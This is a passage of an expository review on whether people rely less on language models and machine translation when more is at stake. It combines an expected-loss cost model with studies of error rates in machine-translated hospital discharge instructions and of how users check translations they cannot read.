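# Do people rely less on language models and machine translation when more is at stake?

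## What matching reliance to the stakes would require

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to a request. Machine translation is translation by software, either a dedicated app or a general language model. People use these tools to get the sense of a foreign web page, draft letters, ask about a symptom, prepare legal papers and tell patients what to do after they leave hospital. Most outputs are good enough for their purpose, but some are wrong, and those usually read as fluently as the rest.

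A common reassurance is that people will judge for themselves when to rely on AI, using an app to translate a menu but calling an interpreter for a consent form. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, cite two 2025 studies that support this claim. Kim and colleagues reported that people prefer to work with AI on tasks for which they are less accountable, and Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues reported that people adjust their trust in algorithms to the stakes. Everyday experience offers some support too. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that few people pick a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

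Safety depends a good deal on whether people rely less on these tools when more is at stake. Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in 8 of every 100 outputs. If each error costs $5, the expected loss from a thousand outputs is $400, the same as from a single output where an error would cost $5,000. A few serious uses can therefore outweigh many trivial ones, and a tool's average error rate gives little idea of the harm it does unless we also know where people use it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review what can happen when people rely too much on models for serious tasks, from unsafe treatment plans to security flaws in generated code that programmers accept. They acknowledge that the documented harms are often isolated cases, and attribute part of the shortage of evidence to a lack of good measures.

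### Reliance, trust and two kinds of calibration

The stakes of an output are the size of the loss if it is wrong and someone acts on it. Shao and colleagues break a similar idea, which they call task criticality, into three parts: whether anyone can undo the result, who outside the conversation will see it, and how much financial, legal or physical damage it could do.

Reliance is acting on a tool's output, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to use a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis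 (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A survey in which most people say they would not trust a chatbot with a medical question is therefore weak evidence about what they do when they have a medical question.

Overreliance means acting on a wrong output. Underreliance means rejecting or avoiding a correct output, or a tool that is better than the alternative. Older research on cockpits and control rooms uses the terms misuse and disuse for these, from Parasuraman and Riley (1997).

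Most recent research is about whether people follow a tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that try to measure this calibration to accuracy. The reassurance about low-stakes use instead concerns calibration to stakes, which means using a fallible tool less, or checking it more, as the loss from an error grows.

Adjusting scrutiny to the stakes is separate from being able to catch errors. A clerk who reads no Vietnamese might accept translated cafeteria signs without checking them and spend twenty minutes on each translated court notice, yet catch no mistakes in either. A bilingual colleague who spots every mistake at a glance could treat signs and notices alike and lose nothing by it. The usual measure of overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, doesn't reflect the stakes either, because it gives a wrong sign the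 same weight as a wrong notice.

### A simple cost model

Engineers have long compared people and machines by expected loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing which should detect faults based on how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how common faults are, how much harm mistakes do and how much correct decisions are worth. Recent models add the option of using the machine and checking its output. A simplified version is enough to show what the claim about low-stakes use requires.

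Let *p* be the chance that a tool's output contains a harmful error and *L* the loss that the error causes. Using the tool without checking has an expected loss of *pL*. Checking takes *c* in time or money and catches a share *d* of the errors, so the expected loss becomes *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Having a person do the work instead costs *h* more than using the tool, and the person makes harmful errors at a rate *q*, so the expected loss is *h* + *qL*.

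Checking is better than unchecked use when *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *c* < *pdL*. In other words, *c* must be less than the loss the check is expected to prevent. Using the human is better than unchecked use when *h* + *qL* < *pL*, or *h* < (*p* − *q*)*L*. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form as the first for chains of AI programs that check one another's work.

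In an invented example, the tool makes a harmful error 8% of the time (*p* = 0.08), the human makes one 1% of the time (*q* = 0.01), and the human costs $40 more. Paying for the human is worthwhile when the loss from an error exceeds $40 ÷ 0.07, or about $571. A $5 check that catches half the tool's errors is worthwhile when the loss exceeds $125. If the check catches only one error in twenty, the threshold rises to $1,250. If it catches none, no loss is large enough to justify it. The table gives the expected cost of each option at four levels of loss.

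| Loss from an error | Tool, unchecked | Tool, check catches 50% | Tool, check catches 5% | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4.00 | $7.00 | $8.80 | $40.50 |
| $500 | $40 | $25 | $43 | $45 |
| $1,000 | $80 | $45 | $81 | $50 |
| $10,000 | $800 | $405 | $765 | $140 |

With the good check, unchecked use is cheapest for stakes up to $125, checked use is cheapest from there to about $1,167, and the human is cheapest beyond that. This pattern matches the reassurance. With the weak check, checked use is never the cheapest choice, because the human is already cheaper at the stakes where checking becomes worthwhile. Someone who has no human to turn to and faces a $10,000 loss would still be right to make the weak check, but it lowers the expected cost only from $800 to $765. An observer would see more care at higher stakes and might overestimate how much protection it gives.

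The human column comes out ahead at high stakes only because *q* is assumed to be smaller than *p*. If the human instead errs 12% of the time and the tool 8%, no loss is large enough to justify choosing the human, and that mistake becomes more expensive as the stakes rise. It costs an extra $44 when the loss is $100 and an extra $440 when the loss is $10,000. Involving a person because a matter is serious makes sense only if the person available does the job better than the tool, which is more likely with a trained interpreter than with a hurried relative who speaks some of the language.

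The model assumes that a check never rejects a good output and that repairing a caught error is free. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops the second assumption. In its model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, at a cost, and may get it wrong. If the redo costs $40 and fails 1% of the time, the same reasoning applies, but the threshold for the good check rises from $125 to about $167.

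Even a perfectly calibrated user will sometimes act on a wrong output. In the example, using the output unchecked is the right choice when an error would lose $50, yet 8 users in 100 will still suffer that loss. Biswas (2026) makes this point formally in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* and prefers to measure regret, the value a person gives up by not choosing the best option available beforehand. By the same reasoning, a list of accidents cannot establish that people chose badly unless we also know what a check or a human would have cost them and how much it would have helped.

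### Four ways the matching can fail

*The user misjudges p.* Someone who believes that the tool errs 1% of the time, when the true figure is 8%, will not make the $5 check until the loss reaches $1,000, although it was already worth making at $125. The same person will never see a reason to hire the human, whose error rate seems no better than the tool's. This user responds to the stakes, but far too late. Such mistakes are easy to make with language models. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate what the models know, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe how a confident tone can be mistaken for reliability. Past success in one kind of task also misleads people. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the things a system does. Someone without it may trust a tool with discharge instructions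 because it did well on restaurant menus.

Experience does not reliably correct the mistake. In Biswas's model, people can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and they learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. The model plausibly assumes that accepting an answer unchecked gives them a weaker, overly optimistic signal, since an unnoticed error can pass as a success. This implies that the people who most need to revise their view of the tool collect the least evidence about it.

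*The user cannot detect errors.* Here *d* is close to zero, and caring more about the outcome barely raises it. Huang and colleagues model the chance of catching an error as depending on both effort and skill, for instance as 1 − *e*^(−*αs*), where *s* is the worker's effort, from 0 to 1, and *α* is their ability to find mistakes. At full effort, a worker with *α* = 3 catches 95% of errors and a worker with *α* = 0.1 catches under 10%. Higher stakes can raise *s*, but the second worker will still miss most errors.

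Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to spot as systems improve, because the outputs look more convincing. Suppose an upgrade halves the tool's error rate to 4% and also halves the share of errors that a reader catches, to 25%. The upgrade cuts errors from 8 to 4 per 100 outputs for a reader who doesn't check, but only from 4 to 3 for one who does. The $5 check is now worth making only when an error would cost more than $500.

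*The user has no affordable alternative.* If the only interpreter costs $1,000 at short notice, the amount at risk that justifies hiring one rises from $571 to about $14,300, and a person with $10,000 at risk is better off using the app, by these figures. The delay in getting an interpreter also counts toward *h*, which matters in an emergency. Some people cannot pay for an interpreter even when one would be worth the price. They may already know exactly how unreliable the tool is, in which case warning them will not change what they do. For some of them, the only alternative to the tool is no help, and avoiding it because the matter is serious may then be the worse mistake.

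*The user does not bear the loss.* An employee who uses a translation app on a patient's instructions weighs their own effort and risk, but a mistake harms the patient. Suppose the loss is $10,000 and the employee feels 1% of it, perhaps through a reprimand. The employee's stake is then $100, below the $125 threshold, so they skip the check, although spending $5 on it would prevent $400 of expected loss. Huang and colleagues center their model on this gap between worker and institution. In their illustrative figures, the institution's loss from a failure is twice the worker's, and the worker can rely too much on the AI even when they reason correctly and know its error rate. The gap can also cause too little reliance, since a professional who would be blamed for an app's mistake but not for an interpreter's has a reason to avoid the app even where it is better.

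Teaching users how often a tool makes mistakes addresses only the first of these four failures. Making them bear the consequences of errors addresses the last, but may only distress them if they can neither find the errors nor afford human help.

### Stakes among other influences on reliance

Researchers on automation treat stakes as one of several influences on reliance. Parasuraman and Riley named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether operators use automation, and warned that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely. For language models, Ibrahim and colleagues group the influences under how correct people think the model is, how correct they think they are themselves, and what they expect to gain or lose from the outcome. Stakes belong to the last group, alongside a person's tolerance for risk. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch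 (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, concentrate on people's confidence in the model and in themselves. They observe that people who are sure of their own skill may be less inclined to take advice even from a system with a demonstrably good record, which can lead to underreliance.

The cost model multiplies these influences together, so raising the stakes alone may not change what a person does. For someone who puts the chance of an error at one in 10,000, the expected loss is one cent when $100 is at risk and $1 when $10,000 is. Neither loss would justify a $5 check, so on their own beliefs this person is right to skip it even after the stakes rise a hundredfold.

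Researchers also disagree about whether people make this trade-off at all. One line of research traces overreliance to mental shortcuts, such as anchoring on the first answer seen, and to a general dislike of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that overreliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against what a right answer is worth to them, though they allow that this weighing may be subconscious. If they are right, people should check more when the reward for being right is larger or when checking is easier. If acceptance is closer to a reflex, higher stakes may worry people without changing their behavior much. Ibrahim and colleagues call overreliance typically unintentional, which fits both accounts about equally well, because a person can decide to skip a check without intending to accept the error it would have caught.

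Ordinary experiments are poorly suited to testing whether people rely less on these tools when more is at stake. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, points out that studies of reliance rarely model how much participants think is at stake, and that those using a high-stakes task, such as a medical diagnosis, attach no real or perceived consequences to a wrong answer. Evidence about people who stand to lose something has to come from hospitals, courts and the minority of laboratory experiments that penalize mistakes.

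## How often machine translation of medical instructions goes wrong

The cost model above needs realistic values for *p*, the chance that a tool's output contains a harmful error, and *q*, the same chance for a human. The closest estimates come from studies of hospital discharge instructions, the written directions that tell patients about their diagnosis, how to take their medicines and which symptoms should bring them back. Doctors often write part of these instructions for an individual patient, so hospitals cannot translate them in advance. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports that a professional translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly several days. In the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong,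 MD, MS*, Khoong, a physician who studies the subject, cites research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received written discharge instructions in it.

### How researchers score a translation

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, collected 100 sets of free-text instructions from emergency clinicians, giving extra weight to visits that changed a patient's medication. They ran all 647 sentences through Google Translate into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators then put the output back into English (backtranslation) so that clinicians could judge it without reading either language. Two clinicians independently judged whether each sentence's overall content was accurate, and a third settled disagreements. Clinicians also graded the possible harm from each inaccurate sentence as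 clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant or life-threatening. The study's harm figures combine the last two grades.

Google Translate got 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones right, and most of its mistakes were harmless. Fifteen Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%) could have done significant harm. One instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it, until the patient had spoken to a kidney doctor. In Spanish this became an instruction to keep the medicine, and in Chinese to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening.

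A spelling or grammar error in the English text multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in each language. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain". An English reader would probably recognize the typo, but the translations described a patch or spot on the back.

The person doing a backtranslation can add mistakes or correct ones that were in the machine translation. Khoong and colleagues had a second translator review the backtranslations that clinicians had marked inaccurate. This removes false alarms, but it cannot recover errors that the first translator corrected. The study also had no human translations for comparison, so it estimates *p* but not *q*.

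Other researchers skip backtranslation and ask people who read both languages to score the output directly. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) used four five-point scales that later studies also use. They rate fluency (grammar and readability), adequacy (how much of the information is kept), meaning (whether the sense and connotation are kept) and severity (the harm an error might do). The raters were native speakers of seven languages, while later studies have mostly hired professional translators.

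Whichever method they use, these researchers score potential harm and do not track what happens to patients. A pharmacist, a bilingual relative or a follow-up call may catch an error before it hurts anyone, so the rates below are closer to the chance that a translated sentence is dangerous than to the chance that a patient is injured.

### From sentences to documents

Patients receive whole documents, so a rate per sentence understates their risk. If each sentence has a chance *r* of a harmful error, and errors occur independently, a document of *n* sentences has at least one harmful error with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a ten-sentence document, the 2019 rates give a probability of about 18% in Spanish (1 − 0.98^10) and about 57% in Chinese (1 − 0.92^10).

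The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true. A hurried doctor who types badly and uses jargon may put several risky sentences into one document, and software that mistranslates a term once may do so each time the term appears. This clustering concentrates the errors in fewer documents, so a smaller share of patients get a document with an error. The share also depends on document length. The sets in the 2019 study averaged about six and a half sentences, for which the formula gives roughly 14% in Spanish and 41% in Chinese. The true shares were at most 15% and 50%, because the 100 sets contained only 15 harmful sentences in Spanish and 50 in Chinese.

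Martos and colleagues counted errors in both professional and machine translations, which allows a better test. They took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued and divided them into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the sections into four languages. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred Azure, which is dedicated translation software, to a language model because they feared that a language model would invent content. Other professional translators, who did not know which version they were reading, scored the severity of the errors in each section. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it. In one such error, a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery was translated as a warning to expect changes in poetry. Pediatricians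 settled the cases where the translators were unsure.

| Language | AI: sections with an impactful error | AI: documents | Professional: sections | Professional: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 24% | 7% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 82% | 14% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 88% | 20% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 97% | 13% | 32% |

The documents averaged 4.35 sections. With that length and the AI's error rates per section, the independence formula predicts that 26% of Spanish documents, 90% of Vietnamese ones and 96% of Chinese ones would contain an impactful error. The observed figures are slightly lower in each language, so the formula gives a fair idea of the scale for the AI's translations. Part of the gap arises because the documents ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and a long document with many errors still counts only once. The formula is less accurate for the professionals'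 Spanish translations, where it also predicts 26% but the ten faulty sections were in only four of the 34 documents (12%).

By these raters' standard, professional translators made an impactful error in more than half of the Chinese documents, far above the 1% assumed for the human in the cost model's invented example. The human translations were still clearly safer in three of the four languages. In Spanish, the AI produced eight faulty documents and the professionals four, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 34. The AI matched the professionals in Spanish on average severity per section, but the study does not show that whole documents translated by the AI are as safe as the professionals'.

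### Language, text and tool

Machine translation of medical instructions is usually most accurate in Spanish and less accurate in languages with less text online. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024), by Ryan Brewster and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-4.0 and Google Translate on 20 standardized sets of instructions for childhood conditions. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both tools had low rates of clinically significant errors, similar to those of professional translators, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. In Haitian Creole, however, the rates were 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professional translators, according to HealthDay (2024). Standardized text is tidier than what a doctor types at the end of a shift, so the tools may make more errors in practice.

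In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on patient-specific emergency instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Chinese, this is a clear improvement on the 81% found for such instructions in 2019. Sentence accuracy was lower for Russian, at about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to the review *Beyond translation* (2026). The potential for clinical harm was at most 6%, which the review gives as a share of whole instruction sets.

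Which tool translates more accurately can depend on the language. Rao, McGee and Seideman (2024), in *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, tested ChatGPT-3.5 in May 2023 on two urology handouts containing 132 sentences. ChatGPT mistranslated 3.8% of the sentences in Spanish, compared with 18.1% for Google Translate. In Vietnamese, ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% and Google Translate 10.6%. In Russian, both tools got more than a third of the sentences wrong. ChatGPT also replaced the last paragraph of one handout with made-up information in both Russian and Vietnamese.

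A later comparison found no such reversal. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency physicians wrote four sets of instructions of 65 to 109 words, adapted from real ones, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. One hospital translator per language scored the Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese translations without knowing which tool had produced them. Average quality was similar, at 3.79 out of 5 for ChatGPT, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. ChatGPT scored significantly higher than Google Translate only in Albanian.

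ChatGPT's translations contained no errors that the translators rated as potentially harmful, while Copilot and Google Translate each produced three translations with such errors, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese. The result for ChatGPT is encouraging, but it is based on only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in 22% of documents would still translate 12 documents without one about one time in twenty. The Albanian translator also noted that ChatGPT had translated the diagnosis in the chest-pain instructions inaccurately, so the finding of no harmful errors depends on which inaccuracies the rater considered harmful.

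Raters can differ widely on where to draw that line, even for the same language. Wu and colleagues found no harmful Vietnamese translations from Google Translate, Copilot or ChatGPT, while Martos and colleagues, in Seattle, found an impactful error in 82% of the AI's Vietnamese documents. For Chinese, Kong and colleagues report a maximum of 6%, compared with 88% in Seattle. Different software and longer documents explain some of this. But the professional translators in Seattle also made impactful errors in 59% of their Chinese documents, far above 6%. The Seattle raters evidently applied a much stricter standard, under which even a delay in care counted.

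A percentage from one study therefore may not apply to another hospital or tool. The gap between machine and professional translation within a single study is more trustworthy, because the same raters judged both by the same standard.

Even for a well-supported language like Spanish, accuracy depends on the kind of text. Rao and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Cornelison and colleagues used Google Translate on counseling points for the top 100 drugs in the United States. It accurately translated only 38% of them into Spanish, compared with 77% into Chinese and 54% into Arabic. Two years earlier, the same tool had accurately translated 92% of the sentences in emergency instructions into Spanish.

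The risk also varies within a document. In the 2019 study, 16% of the Chinese sentences about medication could have caused significant harm, compared with 5% of those explaining a diagnosis or result and none of the 23 greetings. This is partly because a mistranslated greeting is unlikely to injure anyone. But the medication sentences were also inaccurate more often (26%, compared with 19% of all Chinese sentences). Someone who gets used to a translation app through greetings and small talk is therefore seeing it translate the sentences it handles best.

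### Drafts that a linguist corrects

Hospitals can also have a professional correct a machine translation, which is one way to provide the human review that US rules require for important medical text. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with machine translation alone and professional translation alone. They took 20 passages, averaging 75 words, from instructions written by doctors at a children's hospital. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o translated them into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. Professional linguists corrected those drafts, while other linguists translated the English from scratch. Forty-two raters, including linguists, bilingual clinicians and family caregivers, then scored all three versions without knowing how each was produced.

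GPT-4o alone did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Bengali, and did worst in Armenian and Somali. Researchers usually class Bengali with Armenian and Somali as underrepresented online, so that label is not a reliable guide to how well GPT-4o will translate a language. Correcting the drafts closed most of the gaps. In Armenian, average overall quality scores were 2.4 out of 5 for the raw draft, 3.6 for the professional translation and 3.9 for the corrected draft. Corrected drafts also scored higher than professional translations in Bengali and Spanish, and about the same in the other three languages. Raters preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4% of the time.

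Linguists took 7.1 minutes on average to correct a draft, against 16.8 minutes for a translation from scratch. In the cost model, this correction is a check with a high *d*, because the linguist can read both languages. The times exclude administration and queues, which also delay a patient waiting to go home.

The linguists did not always spend the most time on the worst drafts. They spent an average of 11.2 minutes on each Armenian draft, nearly as long as a fresh translation took, and greatly improved its quality. The Somali drafts were also poor, but the linguists spent only 3.9 minutes on each, and the corrected versions scored below the professional translations for adequacy and fluency, although overall quality was similar. Some linguists may have left in wording they would not have chosen themselves. But the study used a single vendor and 20 passages, so the difference could equally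 reflect which linguists did the work.

Two other features limit what a hospital can conclude from these scores. Raters agreed only moderately in five of the six languages. The main results are also averages on a five-point scale, so a rare dangerous sentence among many good ones may barely lower them. A hospital deciding whether corrected drafts are safe enough would want to know how many still contained a clinically significant error.

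### Speech

Spoken instructions are harder to translate because people hesitate, restart and trail off. The patient also has nothing on paper to reread. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) chose 14 segments of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits, averaging 78.5 words each. In early 2026, an investigator read them aloud, including the fillers, into the speech mode of Google Translate, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not heard the English translated both versions back into English, and researchers marked the segments that differed from the original. A clinician with 25 years of experience, who did not know the language or which version came from the app, then judged whether those differences mattered medically.

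The app made a clinically significant error in 28 of 84 outputs (33.3%), and the interpreters in 4 of 84 (4.8%). The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages the study classes as common, and 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. In one case, an instruction to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning."

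Much of the difference between the rate of one in three and the 8% for Chinese in 2019 arises because the first is per segment and the second is per sentence. If a segment contains the equivalent of five sentences and errors are independent, 33.3% per segment corresponds to about 8% per sentence. The app's rate for common languages corresponds to about 3% per sentence.

The sample is small, and all 84 outputs in each condition come from the same 14 segments, so a few awkward passages could push up the rate in every language at once. Only one clinician judged significance. Some of the numbers also conflict, with no explanation. The clinician was supposed to review only segments that the researchers had already marked as wrong, yet Burmese has eight clinical errors and only four linguistic ones, and Swahili has seven and five. The abstract and the results section also give different chi-square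 statistics, 45.07 and 24.00 for clinical errors and 19.78 and 7.12 for linguistic errors. All four are statistically significant, and the app had more clinical errors than the interpreter in every language, so the direction of the finding looks secure. The size of the gap in any one language looks less certain, since in Amharic, for example, the app made four clinical errors and the interpreter three.

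The interpreters had completed a four-week course, and none held national certification from the board the study names. They may be typical of the interpreters a small clinic can find. Feinberg and colleagues warn against generalizing from them to all interpreters, and the Amharic result shows why a user should not assume that *q* is the same for all interpreters.

Language models may handle conversation better than older translation software because they can use what came earlier in the exchange. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. They gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and Google Translate, and read them aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight medical interpreters scored a selection of exchanges for accuracy from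 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for each of the others. UD Talk translates mainly with Google's technology, and its output matched Google Translate's word for word in 87% of exchanges, so the study was closer to a comparison of two systems than of three.

GPT-4o's lead is probably smaller than the scores suggest. An investigator chose the 40 exchanges that the interpreters scored from 2,450 after seeing the outputs, and excluded any that all three tools had translated identically, which were probably among the easiest. GPT-4o also received a prompt that identified each speaker and the type of clinic, which a busy doctor might not type in. Japanese speakers' satisfaction ratings are less clear, because the text reports the highest scores for ChatGPT while the results table lists them under UD Talk. The study supports preferring GPT-4o to Google Translate in this setting, but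 it gives no value for *p* because the interpreters did not score potential harm.

### Turning error rates into decisions

A person deciding whether to rely on a translation needs to know the difference between the tool's error rate and the alternative's. Suppose a professional costs $40 more than the tool, as in the earlier example, and each document with an impactful error counts as one loss. On the figures from Martos and colleagues, the professional is worth the extra money once that loss exceeds about $62 in Somali, $91 in Vietnamese and $136 in Chinese. In Spanish the threshold is $340 if the observed gap in error rates is real. If there is no gap, no loss is large enough to justify the extra $40. People using the same tool on the same documents in the same hospital should therefore rely on it to quite different degrees depending on the patient's language.

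Khoong argues in the UCSF Action Research Center interview that researchers should compare machine translation with English-only instructions, since many patients get those instead of a professional translation. In that comparison, *q* is the chance that a patient who reads little English misses something important in an English document. For some patients, that chance could be far higher than the tool's error rate. Khoong recommends considering machine translation for low-risk communication from English to Spanish, and expects that refusing to use it in low-risk situations will eventually do more harm than using it.

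The user also needs an error rate for the current version of the tool. The OpenAI models in these studies, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are old by late 2026 standards. Only Feinberg and colleagues tested a 2026 release of any tool, Google Translate's speech mode. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the gains so far have been so uneven that a user cannot work out from the older figures how many fewer, or in which languages.

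A hospital can measure how often its translation tool makes mistakes. It can have the tool and a professional translate a few dozen of its own documents, then ask bilingual raters to score both versions without knowing which is which, as the Seattle team did. It would need to check medication and follow-up instructions separately, and repeat the test when the software changes. A nurse translating instructions on a phone while a patient waits to leave can't run this test. The nurse knows what is at stake and what language the patient reads, but has to guess how often the app is wrong.

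## Judging a translation one cannot read

The nurse could compensate for not knowing the app's error rate by checking each output closely. In the cost model, the value of checking depends on *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, and someone who can't read the output seems unlikely to catch any. Researchers have tested this by asking people to act on translations they could not fully check: physicians with Chinese discharge instructions, English speakers with Spanish health advice, and museum visitors with messages from a Spanish speaker.

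### Why fluent output hides errors

A translation can read badly, or it can read well but mean something different from the original. Anyone who knows the output language will notice the first problem, but noticing the second requires understanding both texts. For example, if the translation of a warning not to take ibuprofen leaves out the "not", the sentence is still grammatical.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018) note in *Fluency Over Adequacy* that neural translation software produces more fluent text than earlier systems, but that this text is sometimes unrelated to the original when the software lacks suitable training data. In their pilot study, 89 people in the United States read five news translations. After each one, they rated their trust in the system and then saw a human translation of the same passage. The fourth translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent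 but misleading for a third.

The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not clearly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants did not rate the misleading translation any lower even after reading the human version. Some may not have noticed that the two disagreed, since nobody tested whether they had understood the human version, and they lost nothing by being misled. The study also used only one misleading passage.

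These participants could at least read the output. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "outbound translation" for the nurse's situation, in which the writer may not know the target language at all. A nurse who doesn't know it cannot judge even the fluency of what the patient will read.

### Backtranslation and quality estimation

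People who can't read a translation can check it by backtranslation, which means translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. The researchers who scored medical translations had bilingual people translate the text back, but an ordinary user does it with the app. Like a human backtranslator, the app can add new mistakes or hide earlier ones. For example, software that translates an idiom word for word may turn it back into the original words. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites "tit for tat" as a phrase that was translated badly but came back perfectly.

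Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested the method on free online systems and found it a poor predictor of quality. According to *INVAR-Agri*, later researchers got better results by comparing meaning instead of wording, but only when ranking whole systems. Agreement with human ratings stayed weak for single sentences, which the nurse has to judge.

Backtranslation can help find translation errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used it to pick out suspect sentences among 3,000 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the 20% that changed most in backtranslation would have found 67% of the major errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size. However, fewer than one in four of the selected sentences contained a major error.

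The user still has to notice the difference between the original and the backtranslation. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people an English text beside an English version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Some saw a version that dropped much of the content to make it easier to read, and others saw one that kept more. People rated the fuller version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale for simple stories, but the difference was 0.02 points for passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The researchers tested the two versions in separate periods, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that people can miss lost content even when both texts are in their own language, at least if the original is hard to follow.

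The other substitute is quality estimation, in which software scores a translation without a correct version for comparison. Developers typically train it on translations that people have already rated. It learns to predict general quality, but one wrong word in a long sentence may be dangerous if it changes a dose. The system that Zouhar and colleagues built relied mainly on the probability that the translation software had assigned to each word, and they warn that this may not reveal a mistranslated number or name. More recent scoring software has a similar weakness. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that automatic measures are least reliable on subtle differences of meaning.

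Either substitute could also reassure people without helping them. Zouhar and colleagues had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms in Czech or Estonian, using different combinations of aids. Seeing a backtranslation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations they submitted. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and translation quality was only 0.14.

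### Physicians deciding on Chinese instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared the two substitutes in a study of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions into Chinese. Bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated nine as posing a moderate, high or life-threatening risk. The researchers had favored complex sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were far more common than in ordinary use.

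As a baseline, every physician first judged the 28 sentences with only the English and the Chinese. For each one, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again with a randomly assigned aid. Thirty-five physicians saw Google's backtranslation. The other 30 saw one of three labels for each translation, based on a quality-estimation score: the meaning was consistent with the source, the translation retained most of it, or it missed significant parts.

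The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A correct decision made with confidence *c* scores *c*/5, and a wrong one scores −*c*/5, so a physician who is wrong loses a full point if certain but only 0.2 if very unsure. The average over all sentences, expressed as a percentage, can range from −100 to 100.

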